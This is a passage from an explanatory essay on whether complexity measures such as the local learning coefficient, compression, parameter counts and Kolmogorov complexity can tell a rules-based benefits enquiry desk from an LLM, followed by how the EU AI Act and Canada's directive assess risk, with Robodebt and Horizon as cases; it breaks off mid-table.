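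In theory, the coefficient has two properties an auditor would want. It stays the same if a developer rewrites the network in an equivalent form, and it can differ between two networks with the same loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network can reach a given loss either by memorising its training data or by finding a general solution, which takes up less of the network's capacity. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower coefficient. So the coefficient might reveal that the supplier had replaced an LLM that memorised the caseworkers' answers with one that works them out.

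The local learning coefficient is difficult to measure. Researchers estimate it by randomly changing the model's parameters, keeping them near their trained values, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The method of Lau and colleagues was accurate on simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which the correct value is known from theory. The correct value for LLMs is unknown, so estimates for them can't be checked in the same way.

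Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia, a family of openly available language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They got values in the hundreds, which they call unrealistic for networks of this size. The results also depend on the procedure's settings, so the researchers compare only stages of one model's training under the same settings. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip.

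*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) reported a more basic problem. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the standard procedure moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the immediate surroundings of the trained model.

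Ji and colleagues used smaller disturbances and compared the results with the effect of switching off each of the model's 144 components. On an artificial bracket-matching task, components with higher coefficients tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The largest models in the earlier applications they report have 6.9 and 9 billion parameters, about the size of the desk's LLM and far smaller than today's leading models.

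An auditor could perhaps use the coefficient to track changes in one model over time, but it is too sensitive to the settings to be used for comparing products from different suppliers. None of these studies relates it to recorded harm or to the cost of an audit.

### How far a model's file will shrink

Compression gives a more practical measure of how much a model contains. Ordinary compression software would probably reduce the desk's table from 300 kilobytes to about 100. The usual method for the LLM is quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a few allowed values. Using 4 bits per parameter allows 16 values. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes 3 to 4 bits as a reasonable compromise between size and performance, and cites experimental work at 1.58 bits.

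| Version of the desk | Bits per parameter | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| LLM before compression | 16 | 16 gigabytes |
| LLM, common quantisation | 4 | 4 gigabytes |
| LLM, experimental quantisation | 1.58 | 1.6 gigabytes |
| Table, uncompressed | None | 0.0003 gigabytes |

Even the smallest LLM file is about 5,000 times the size of the table. These figures are based on file sizes, not on the length of the shortest program that would give the same 500 answers.

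Developers can also prune a model by removing parameters. Urdshals and colleagues cite work in which removing about half the weights, in a pattern that Nvidia's chips support, roughly doubled the speed. In their own experiment, they removed attention heads (the parts of an LLM that compare tokens) at random and briefly retrained the models, but the results were too erratic to compare with the local learning coefficient.

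Their quantisation results were much smoother. They rounded Pythia's parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of allowed values a model needed rose almost linearly with its coefficient, and a straight line explained 98% of the variation. This is some evidence that the two quantities measure the same thing. But both rise during training, so a shared trend could account for much of the match.

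A rise of 0.5 is also large, since it increases perplexity by about 65%. On OpenAI's test text, the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that began to solve open mathematical problems was only 0.23. The experiment therefore shows when a model starts to break down, but it doesn't show how far a developer can compress the model without anyone noticing.

Average loss can hide changes that matter to users. Urdshals and colleagues point out that the choice of test text determines which abilities a compressed model keeps. The desk's LLM always picks the most probable token, so rounding could reverse a close choice between "can" and "cannot". An office that quantised the model would have to check all 500 answers again, even if the loss had barely changed.

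### A guarantee from a short description

Description length does have one mathematical link to assurance. If a model with a short description fits a lot of data, it probably found a real pattern, because there are too few short descriptions for one to fit by luck. Wilson presents a formula that makes this precise. For a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, it holds with 95% confidence that:

error rate on new cases ≤ error rate on training cases + √((0.69 × bits + 3) / (2 × cases))

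Suppose the benefits office trains a decision tree on 10,000 past claims. The tree has seven tests, each comparing one of 16 facts about the claimant with a cut-off. Rahmouni suggests a way to count the bits needed to describe such a tree, and a version of his scheme gives 15 for its shape, 28 for the choice of facts and 8 for the final decisions. Another 98 bits are enough to write the seven cut-offs as whole numbers up to 16,383, which brings the total to 149. For a description of this length, the formula guarantees that the error rate on new claims is at most about 7 percentage points higher than on the old ones. For a description 100 times as long, the margin is 72 points, which is too large to be useful.

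The formula also works for some neural networks. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters for which researchers proved, with at least 95% confidence, that the error rate on a standard set of small images is at most 16.6%.

For LLMs, the guarantees are much weaker. In an example by Finzi and colleagues, a typical model has a training loss of about 2, and the theory guarantees a loss below about 3.8 under its assumptions. Random guessing would give a loss of 11. The guarantee therefore allows a perplexity of 45 for a model whose perplexity in training was about 7. It also covers only next-token prediction on text like the training text, so it doesn't show whether advice on housing costs is correct.

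Even the decision tree's guarantee holds only if new claims come from the same population as the old ones, and "error" means disagreement with the decisions in the records. If caseworkers had followed an unlawful rule like Robodebt's, a tree that copied them perfectly would have an error rate of zero. The formula can help an auditor decide how many cases a simple learned model needs, but no study cited here shows that models with shorter descriptions cause less harm or cost less to audit.

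### What this means for a threshold on parameters

A law based on parameter counts would be easy to apply to a published model, but developers could easily avoid it. For example, a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million parameters. A developer can replace it with the product of two smaller matrices, 4,000 by 1,000 and 1,000 by 4,000, which have 8 million parameters in total. If the original matrix contained enough redundancy, the model will work almost as well as before.

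A parameter threshold would cause problems even if developers were honest. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so a threshold set between their parameter counts would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. A mixture-of-experts model might exceed the threshold if all its parameters are counted but not if only the active ones are.

Raising a threshold on parameter count tenfold would allow models that contain more information, but less than ten times as much. Finzi and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the information in each Pythia model by adding up how much worse it predicted each piece of text during training than at the end. For models trained on text in proportion to their size, the limit grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so it was only about three times as high for a model with ten times as many parameters.

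A threshold on the number of changed parameters would be no better for deciding when a modified model needs a new assessment. Urdshals and colleagues cite an experiment in which adjusting just 200 numbers adapted a language model with 335 million parameters to a new task, with about 90% of the performance of full retraining.

File size is more useful for security. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a thief would need about 21 minutes to copy the desk's 16-gigabyte LLM, or about 5 minutes if he first quantised it to 4 bits per parameter. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that better estimates of how far a model can shrink could help developers decide how to protect its weights. A rule that limits how much data may leave a server should therefore be based on the smallest useful version of the model, not the file the developer stores.

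## Can any measure tell a rules-based system from an LLM that gives the same outputs?

An auditor who can open the files can easily tell the two versions of the enquiry desk apart by size, since one takes up 300 kilobytes and the other 16 gigabytes, but this isn't possible from the questions and answers alone. Whether a more sophisticated measure would help depends on what "the same outputs" means.

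Two systems can match on every input that somebody has tested, or on every input they could receive. Behind the fixed menu, the desk's two versions match in both senses, because the office has tried all 500 questions on the menu. If the office adds a free-text box to both versions, it can't be certain from those 500 answers that they would match on any other question. The set of possible inputs depends on where the assessor draws the boundary, with 500 at the menu and a vast number at the LLM's own input.

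### Why boundary measures give equal scores

For systems that match on every possible input, a short proof settles the question. Let *R*(*S*) be the complete list of a system's inputs, each paired with its output. A measure *M* depends only on this list if there is one rule *g*, the same for all systems, such that *M*(*S*) = *g*(*R*(*S*)). The table and the LLM have the same list, so:

*M*(table) = *g*(*R*(table)) = *g*(*R*(LLM)) = *M*(LLM)

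The proof holds for any rule *g*. It also covers systems that vary their answers at random, as long as the list gives the probability of each output, and conversations, as long as each input includes the whole exchange so far. If two systems match on every tested input, any measure calculated from the test results alone will give them equal scores, even if their complete lists differ.

The proof covers functional size when the measurer applies the same requirements and boundary to both versions. Functional size uses less information than the full list, since it ignores which answer belongs to which question. The proof also covers benchmark scores if testers mark only the answers. A tester who also times the replies is measuring more than the outputs and might notice that the LLM is slower, but a supplier could easily add a two-second delay to the table's answers.

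Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish two systems that give the same answers. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the right answer to every question, and that program is the same whichever system the answers came from. For the desk, its length is at most about 100 kilobytes, the size of the compressed table plus a few lines of code to unpack it. The LLM is a much longer program that produces the same answers.

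No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. Suppose a million-bit program could. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all possible texts in order and print the first with a complexity above two million bits. The combined program would be only slightly longer than a million bits, yet it would print a text that no program shorter than two million bits can produce. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but there is no general way to show that a shorter program doesn't exist.

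### The scores side by side

| Measure | Type | Table | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional size | Boundary | 4 CFP | 4 CFP |
| Answers that match the caseworkers' text | Boundary | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Kolmogorov complexity of the 500 answers | Boundary | At most about 100 kilobytes | The same |
| Training compute | Internal | 0 | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Work per answer | Internal | At most 500 comparisons | 3.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP |
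| Pretraining loss | Internal | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Lines of code | Internal | 4 | About 700 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Internal | 2 | More than 2, probably below 501 |
| Parameters | Internal | 0 | 8 billion |
| Storage | Internal | 300 kilobytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Storage after compression | Internal | About 100 kilobytes | 1.6 to 4 gigabytes |

Every internal measure separates this pair, but some may not reliably identify an LLM in other cases. For example, the LLM has the higher cyclomatic complexity here, but the rules-based system would probably score higher if the programmer had written its rules as 500 branches.

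### Do internal measures identify the kind of system?

Most of these scores are easy to inflate. A supplier who wanted to sell the table as advanced AI could add a 16-gigabyte file of random numbers and have the program do trillions of pointless multiplications with them before it prints each stored answer. The table would then store as many numbers as the LLM and do as much arithmetic. It would be larger than the LLM after compression, because random numbers don't compress. An auditor could expose this by deleting the file and showing that the answers to the 500 questions don't change. But the supplier could get around that test by encrypting the answers with the random numbers as the key, so that the program fails without the file.

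A supplier that wants low scores can do the opposite. It asks the LLM all 500 questions, saves the replies, and installs only the saved file. The LLM's replies match the caseworkers' text exactly, so if the supplier uses the same format, this file is byte-for-byte identical to the table the caseworkers wrote. No measure of the finished system's outputs or internals can then show whether people or an LLM produced the contents.

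Rules that people wrote can also take the form of a neural network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that converts written rules into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs. A programmer writes the rules in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. The program builds a graph of the steps, works out which values each step can produce, and turns each step into a piece of network. It then arranges the pieces in layers and fills in the weight matrices, without any training.

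One example calculates, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The finished network keeps 14 numbers for each token. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the token is an "x", and one holds the running share. Two of the network's four layers do nothing, because the standard design alternates two types of layer and the rules need only one of each.

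The desk's table could go through the same process. As *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes, Tracr can build a lookup table out of matrices for any function with a finite set of inputs. A simple layer with one unit per question would need about 500,000 weights to link 500 questions to 500 numbered answers, and ordinary code could then print the answer matching the number the layer outputs. The resulting neural network would have half a million parameters and use no training compute, and caseworkers would have written every rule in it.

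An auditor might recognise such a network because all but about 1,000 of its weights would be zero. Lindner and colleagues say their compiled models can be sparse and inefficient, and are not necessarily realistic. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to convert compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. The distribution of a network's weights is therefore weak evidence of whether it was compiled or trained.

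Training can also produce readable rules. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes work by Friedman and colleagues, who trained transformers under constraints that let a programmer convert the trained model into a program people can read. An auditor could check the rules in that program line by line, even though nobody wrote them.

Internal measures thus capture how much an implementation stores and how much computation it does, but not who wrote its rules or whether anyone can read them. The distinction between a rules-based system and an LLM depends on both a system's form and its history, and the history can't always be recovered from the finished system.

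### The argument from resources

One can reply that these examples work only because the desk is tiny. An LLM accepts any text, and a table that did the same would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 100-token prompts is:

50,000<sup>100</sup> ≈ 10<sup>470</sup>

The table would need a row for each possible prompt. At the desk's average of 600 bytes per answer, a table covering every two-token prompt would take 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A table for three-token prompts would take 75 petabytes, enough to fill a large storage centre, and each further token multiplies the size by 50,000. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a rough limit, based on cosmology, of 10<sup>122</sup> bits for any process that anyone could observe. The table would pass that limit at 26 tokens, or about 20 words.

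This strong reply gives the auditor a usable test that combines file size with the breadth of questions the system can answer. A 16-gigabyte file has room for about 27 million uncompressed answers of the desk's usual length. If the auditor draws questions at random from a much larger set and nearly all the replies are specific and correct, the system can't be a plain table of that size.

The figure of 10<sup>470</sup> exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. The philosopher Ned Block cites an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes, admittedly at random, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. Answers to all 10<sup>15</sup> would take up 600 petabytes, which the largest data centres could probably hold, but a caseworker who wrote one answer a minute would need about two billion years to write them all. If claimants could ask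 a follow-up question, the table would need 10<sup>30</sup> rows.

The argument also applies to tables more than to rules in general. A short program with a few simple rules can add any two 20-digit numbers, which covers about 10<sup>40</sup> possible pairs. A rules-based system can match an LLM on an enormous number of inputs if people know the pattern behind the right answers. "Narrow" therefore has to mean a subject whose patterns people can write down. Nobody has yet done this for open-ended text, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it's impossible.

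*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that, for some kinds of rules, an idealised transformer can be far smaller than a rules-based system that gives the same outputs. The paper compares transformers with finite automata, which work like flowcharts, moving between a fixed set of states as they read each symbol. A small transformer can check a count that runs up to 2<sup>2<sup>*N*</sup></sup>, while its size grows only moderately with *N*. An automaton needs at least about one state for each step of the count, which is more than 10<sup>308</sup> states when *N* = 10.

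Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved a limit on this advantage. Any transformer of the type they studied has an equivalent formula in temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, but the formula may be exponentially longer and far too long to write down. The extreme gaps come from transformers built to contain huge counters, and the proof doesn't show that trained LLMs contain anything similar.

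### Block's lookup table

Philosophers have argued about giant tables for decades. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. On this view, a machine is intelligent if it passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

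Block imagines a team that lists every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new message from the judge, it searches again using everything typed so far. The machine would respond sensibly for the whole hour, but in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its replies belongs to the team that wrote the list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

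Critics have objected to the size of the list in this example. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> sensible sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list would contain 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. Block accepts this but says the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing about what the word "intelligence" means. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) argues that the objection to the Turing test is invalid because the laws of physics don't allow such a machine. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he estimates that no memorising machine could pass a test longer than a few seconds.

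Another critic argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's use of language, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Block's example shows that good answers don't logically determine the mechanism behind them. This matters to an auditor even though she doesn't have to decide whether the enquiry desk is intelligent. Shieber's reply shows that physical limits can rule out some mechanisms, but the desk's 500 questions are far too few for those limits to help. The auditor therefore can't infer the desk's mechanism from its answers alone.

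Block also considers a rule under which a machine counts as intelligent only if the resources it needs don't grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. He answers that anyone who adds this condition has already conceded his point, because resources are a fact about the inside of the machine. The test based on breadth and file size also depends on such a fact, because the auditor has to know how large the file is and can't learn that from the answers.

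She also has to know that the answers come from that file. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because somebody at the other end is thinking of them. Similarly, a supplier could install a program of a few kilobytes that forwards each question to an LLM on another company's server. The program would score low because it has no parameters and almost no code, but its scores would not measure the LLM that produces the answers.

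### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that nobody can verify how an AI system will behave, whatever access they have. They usually rely on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never tells a claimant to stop paying rent". If some programs have the property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

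To prove this, suppose a perfect checker for the rent advice exists. For any program *P*, a programmer could write a new program that runs *P* silently and, if *P* ever finishes, tells the claimant to stop paying rent. The new program gives the bad advice exactly when *P* finishes, so checking it would show whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

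The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's structure, however, so an auditor may still be able to check them. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to check. Parameter counts, lines of code, and whether a system is a table or a neural network are also structural properties, because systems with identical behaviour can differ in them. The theorem also doesn't rule out a correct answer about a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out.

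It also doesn't apply to systems with firm limits on their size and running time, where an assessor can in principle check every case, as *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) explains. The desk with its menu is such a system, and an assessor can check all 500 cases in an afternoon. An LLM that accepts up to 100 tokens and must stop after a fixed number of tokens is one too. But a computer that checked a trillion trillion prompts every second would need about 10<sup>446</sup> seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

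There are cleverer methods than trying every prompt, but they have limits too. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a program can decide if any input makes a given transformer produce a particular output. The transformers it covers classify text instead of writing it. No general method exists for the idealised versions that theorists often use. A method does exist for versions that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, but its worst-case running time grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem.

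Bergsträßer and colleagues found a similar barrier to checking whether two transformers always give the same outputs. In the worst case, any method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformers. The same comparison is quick for two standard deterministic automata. An office that replaces one system with another can therefore often get a guarantee that nothing has changed if both are simple sets of rules, but it will usually have to rely on tests if both are transformers.

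These are worst cases, and a particular model may be much easier to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't contain large counters, which might be easier to verify. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose that developers build AI from parts they have already proved safe, with a guarantee that the system always stops. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about a fixed system doesn't carry over to the system after it modifies itself. This is a serious problem for software that rewrites itself constantly, but a benefits office that updates its desk twice a year can repeat the check each time if it has the resources.

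### Which differences matter for risk?

Four differences between the table and the LLM seem most relevant to risk: how they behave on untested inputs, how they respond to small changes in wording, whether somebody can trace an error to its cause, and what an update does. If the two systems match on every possible input, they can't differ in the first two ways. They can still differ in how easily people trace errors and make updates, because those depend on how the system is built. An assessor can test all four without a measure of complexity.

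An assessor can learn how the table handles every possible input by reading its four lines of code, which show that any question outside the table produces the notice that no answer is available. For an LLM with a free-text box, she has to test a sample of inputs. If a system gives wrong answers at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random questions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After 300 random questions without an error, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would answer all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time.

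An error rate of 1% may not be good enough. If the desk receives a million questions a year, that rate means 10,000 wrong answers. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 questions answered without an error. The LLM could answer them in about two hours on one A100 at 40% utilisation, but a caseworker who marked one reply a minute would need about three years of working time. The result would also apply only to questions like those in the sample, so it wouldn't cover an intruder who searches for the one phrasing that breaks the system.

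The assessor can test how the system handles changes in wording. A claimant might type "Can I claim while studying?" instead of the menu's "Can I claim while I am studying?" For each menu question, she can have caseworkers write ten rewordings that should get the same advice and a few similarly worded questions that should get different advice, such as "Can I claim after I finish studying?" She then counts how often the advice changes when it shouldn't and how often it stays the same when it should change.

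The table looks for an exact match, so it would probably reply to almost all the rewordings that no answer is available, which is inconvenient for the claimant but fairly safe. The LLM would probably answer most of them correctly and get a few wrong in a confident tone. The assessor should count refusals separately from wrong advice, since a single accuracy score would make the table look worse than it is. The test works on any system that accepts text. A rules-based desk that searched for keywords could do worse than either version, because it might give the same advice for "while studying" and "after studying".

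An assessor can test how easily staff trace and repair errors by planting some. A colleague secretly changes ten answers, by editing rows of the table or by retraining the LLM on false text. The staff then receive complaints about the wrong answers, and the assessor records how long they take to find and repair each cause and whether their repairs change any other answers. In the table, the cause is the edited row. With the LLM, the staff may find the false text if somebody kept the training data, but they will have much more trouble finding which parameters to change.

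Research on reading rules out of weights may eventually narrow this gap. The rules inside a model compiled with Tracr are known in advance, so Lindner and colleagues propose using such models to check whether tools for explaining neural networks give correct explanations. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the original program from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. An auditor who relied on this model could still have the wrong rules in more than a quarter of cases, and compiled weights are much simpler than those of a trained LLM.

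Some rules-based systems are hard to trace too. In an expert system with 5,000 interacting rules, a wrong conclusion can depend on twenty rules that each look reasonable alone. The planted errors would reveal this difficulty, which the label "rules-based" would hide.

When a benefit rate changes, the assessor can list in advance which answers should change, then compare the full set of answers before and after the update. Comparing the old and new files shows every changed row in the table, but for the LLM it would show only that a huge number of parameters had changed slightly. The office therefore has to repeat all 500 questions for the LLM and, if there is a free-text box, the sampling and rewordings too. The assessor can usefully report the number of unintended changes for each intended one, which should be zero for the table.

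On these four tests, the file of saved LLM replies would do as well as the caseworkers' table, because their contents are identical. The risk in daily use depends more on the form of the installed system than on who or what wrote its contents. Authorship still matters because somebody who knows the law has presumably read every answer that caseworkers wrote, but perhaps not those an LLM generated.

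### Inspection and records

If an assessor only wants to know which kind of system is running, inspecting it is better than measuring it. She can open the folder on the office's server and see whether it contains a readable table or 16 gigabytes of numbers. She can also check which outside servers the program contacts, which would expose a hidden connection to someone else's LLM. To confirm that the table produces the desk's answers, she can change one row and see whether the answer changes.

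Development records show where a system's contents came from, which its files can't. Drafts with caseworkers' names and dates support the claim that people wrote the answers. Training logs, lists of training data and bills for computing time point to a model. Some laws define AI partly by how a system arrives at its outputs, so this evidence may also determine whether a law applies. Records can be incomplete or false, so the assessor should check them against the system. If a supplier says that caseworkers wrote 500 answers, it should also be able to put the assessor in touch with them.

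Inspecting the weights currently adds less. It can show that a system contains a neural network and how large that network is. But it can't reliably show whether people wrote the system's rules or training produced them, as compiled and converted transformers demonstrate. It also doesn't yet give a readable account of everything a trained LLM might do.

After approval, the office can detect a swap with a cryptographic hash, which doesn't measure complexity. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character in practice always produces a different code. If the assessor records the table's hash on the day she approves it, anyone can later confirm within seconds that the same file is still in place. The hash can't show whether a change is important, because correcting a spelling mistake and switching to an LLM both produce a new code. If the desk runs on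 the supplier's servers, the office also has to trust the supplier to calculate the hash from the file actually used to answer questions.

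## How do regulators assess risk without a complexity measure?

Much AI law relies on descriptions of systems instead of numbers, and inspecting a system and reading its records provides such a description. The EU's AI Act covers software that fits a definition in words. Canada's government scores its own systems, but most of the points depend on how a department uses a system, whom the system affects and what data it needs.

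### What "infers" means in the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system by seven features. Ordinary software has several of them, since it runs on a machine, serves some objective and produces outputs that can influence its surroundings. An AI system also works with some autonomy and may, but need not, keep learning after deployment. The requirement that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" excludes the most software.

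Recital 12 defines inference broadly, to include both producing outputs when a system is used and deriving models or algorithms from data when it is built. Machine learning qualifies, as do logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The recital excludes systems that only execute "rules defined solely by natural persons". An expert system seems to fit both the definition and the exclusion, because it draws conclusions from rules that people wrote.

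The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it approved in draft in February 2025 and adopted in July, try to clarify the line between AI systems and other software. Software counts as "basic data processing", and falls outside the Act, if it follows fixed human instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its lifecycle. A database query for last month's customers is therefore excluded. An early expert system for medical diagnosis is covered, because it reaches a conclusion by applying doctors' encoded knowledge to a patient's symptoms. So a system made entirely of human-written rules can still be AI if it reasons with the rules instead of just carrying them out.

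That distinction is hard to apply, and the Commission's own examples conflict. It lists search methods as an AI technique but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves. It counts medical expert systems as AI in one passage and refers to "non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, finds no obvious logic in the examples and concludes that the guidelines magnify the contradictions in Recital 12.

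Some of the exclusions in effect test for complexity without measuring it. A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is outside the definition even if it uses machine learning, because a basic statistical rule would perform as well. Some models that speed up mathematical optimisation are also outside it, and the Commission accepts many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. But neither the age of a technique nor the quality of its predictions indicates how much harm it can do.

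The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission also rejects any automatic test or complete list, so each system needs its own assessment.

### The two desks under this test

The LLM version of the enquiry desk is an AI system, even though its menu is fixed and its parameters do not change after deployment. The Commission gives language models that learn to predict the next token as an example of machine learning.

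The table is probably not an AI system. Finding the row for question 17 is much like a database query, and caseworkers specified every output exactly. The table might still qualify because the guidelines list "searching" and "matching" among the operations that knowledge-based systems use to reason, and it does contain expert knowledge. An expert system that combined thousands of rules to work out its advice would much more clearly be an AI system.

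The hardest case is the file of saved LLM replies, which is identical to the caseworkers' table. People didn't "solely" define its contents, and the exclusion for basic data processing applies only if no learning took place at any stage. On this reading, the file is an AI system but the caseworkers' table isn't. A supplier could argue that the LLM was only a drafting tool and that the finished product is an ordinary table, and the guidelines don't settle the point.

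The answer makes little difference for the desk. The European Commission expects the Act to impose no duties for the vast majority of AI systems, and the heavier duties depend on how a system is used. If the office ran the LLM version, it would probably have to tell claimants that they are dealing with AI. Neither version looks high-risk, since the desk gives general information and doesn't assess anyone's claim.

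If the office let the LLM decide who receives benefits, the system would fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for those uses to 2 December 2027. It did not change the definition of an AI system, but it added a category for expert and knowledge-based systems to the codes that certification bodies use when applying to assess high-risk AI. EU legislators evidently expect some rules-based systems to be high-risk.

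### Robodebt and Horizon

Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Annex III covers decisions to reclaim public benefits, but only when an AI system makes or supports them, and Robodebt followed a fixed instruction to divide a year's income by 26. A European government that ran the same scheme would have to be held accountable under other laws.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt's rule spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the rule produces a debt of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, even though she owes nothing.

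The royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way didn't fit the legislation. Staff used to investigate discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for details. The scheme ended most of that work, and people had to disprove their debts with payslips that could be years old. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

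The unlawful claims averaged roughly A$4,000 a person. The Federal Court, which approved a settlement in 2021, said the government had already collected about A$750 million of the money.

The UK Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Errors in the software made some branches appear to be short of money. The Post Office demanded that the people running them make up the difference, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these cases. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to such evidence. In 2024 Parliament took the rare step of overturning hundreds of convictions by statute.

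Robodebt shows that simple software can be unsafe. Its central rule had a cyclomatic complexity of 2 and used no training compute, so a regulator who ranked systems by either measure would have put it near the bottom. Horizon is weaker evidence because, although it used no machine learning, it was a large system that connected thousands of branches, and a regulator who measured code size might well have noticed it.

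Neither case shows that complexity is irrelevant. An LLM that calculated the same debts might have made more errors, or errors that were harder to find. We know about these two systems because they led to public inquiries, and nobody has counted the simple programs that did no harm. To test whether complexity is a good proxy for risk, researchers would need many systems with similar uses and a record of the harm each one did. No study cited here has such data.

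In both cases, a powerful institution treated the computer's output as proof, applied it to large numbers of people and left each of them to show that it was wrong. No measure of the software would capture this, but an assessor can ask about it without examining the code.

### Annex XIII: criteria without weights

The EU allows for some of this context when it assesses general-purpose models. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold poses systemic risk. The criteria cover the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, its training compute, and its types of input and output. They also cover its benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

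The annex doesn't weight its factors or set a pass mark. Under Recital 111, the European Commission makes an overall assessment, though it advises that a single factor, such as autonomy or tool use, can be decisive. A developer can't avoid designation just by keeping one number low, or calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

Carey (2025) makes this uncertainty his main complaint in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that "systemic risk" in the Act mostly expresses how little anyone knows about the effects of these models. He also objects that the classification is all or nothing, and that it applies to models while harm comes from the systems people build with them. At the desk, for example, a free-text box would raise the risk to claimants without changing the underlying model. The Act's rules on high-risk systems are meant to cover such changes, but they apply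 only to listed uses. Annex XIII doesn't help to compare the table with the LLM either, because the table contains no general-purpose model to designate.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has a scoring method that applies to both simple software and AI models. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). Departments therefore don't have to decide whether their software "infers". The directive covers a spreadsheet formula as well as an LLM if they do the same administrative job.

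A department first fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. The percentage of those points that a system scores determines its impact level, and the directive's requirements increase with the level.

| Level | Share of points | Impact | Peer review |
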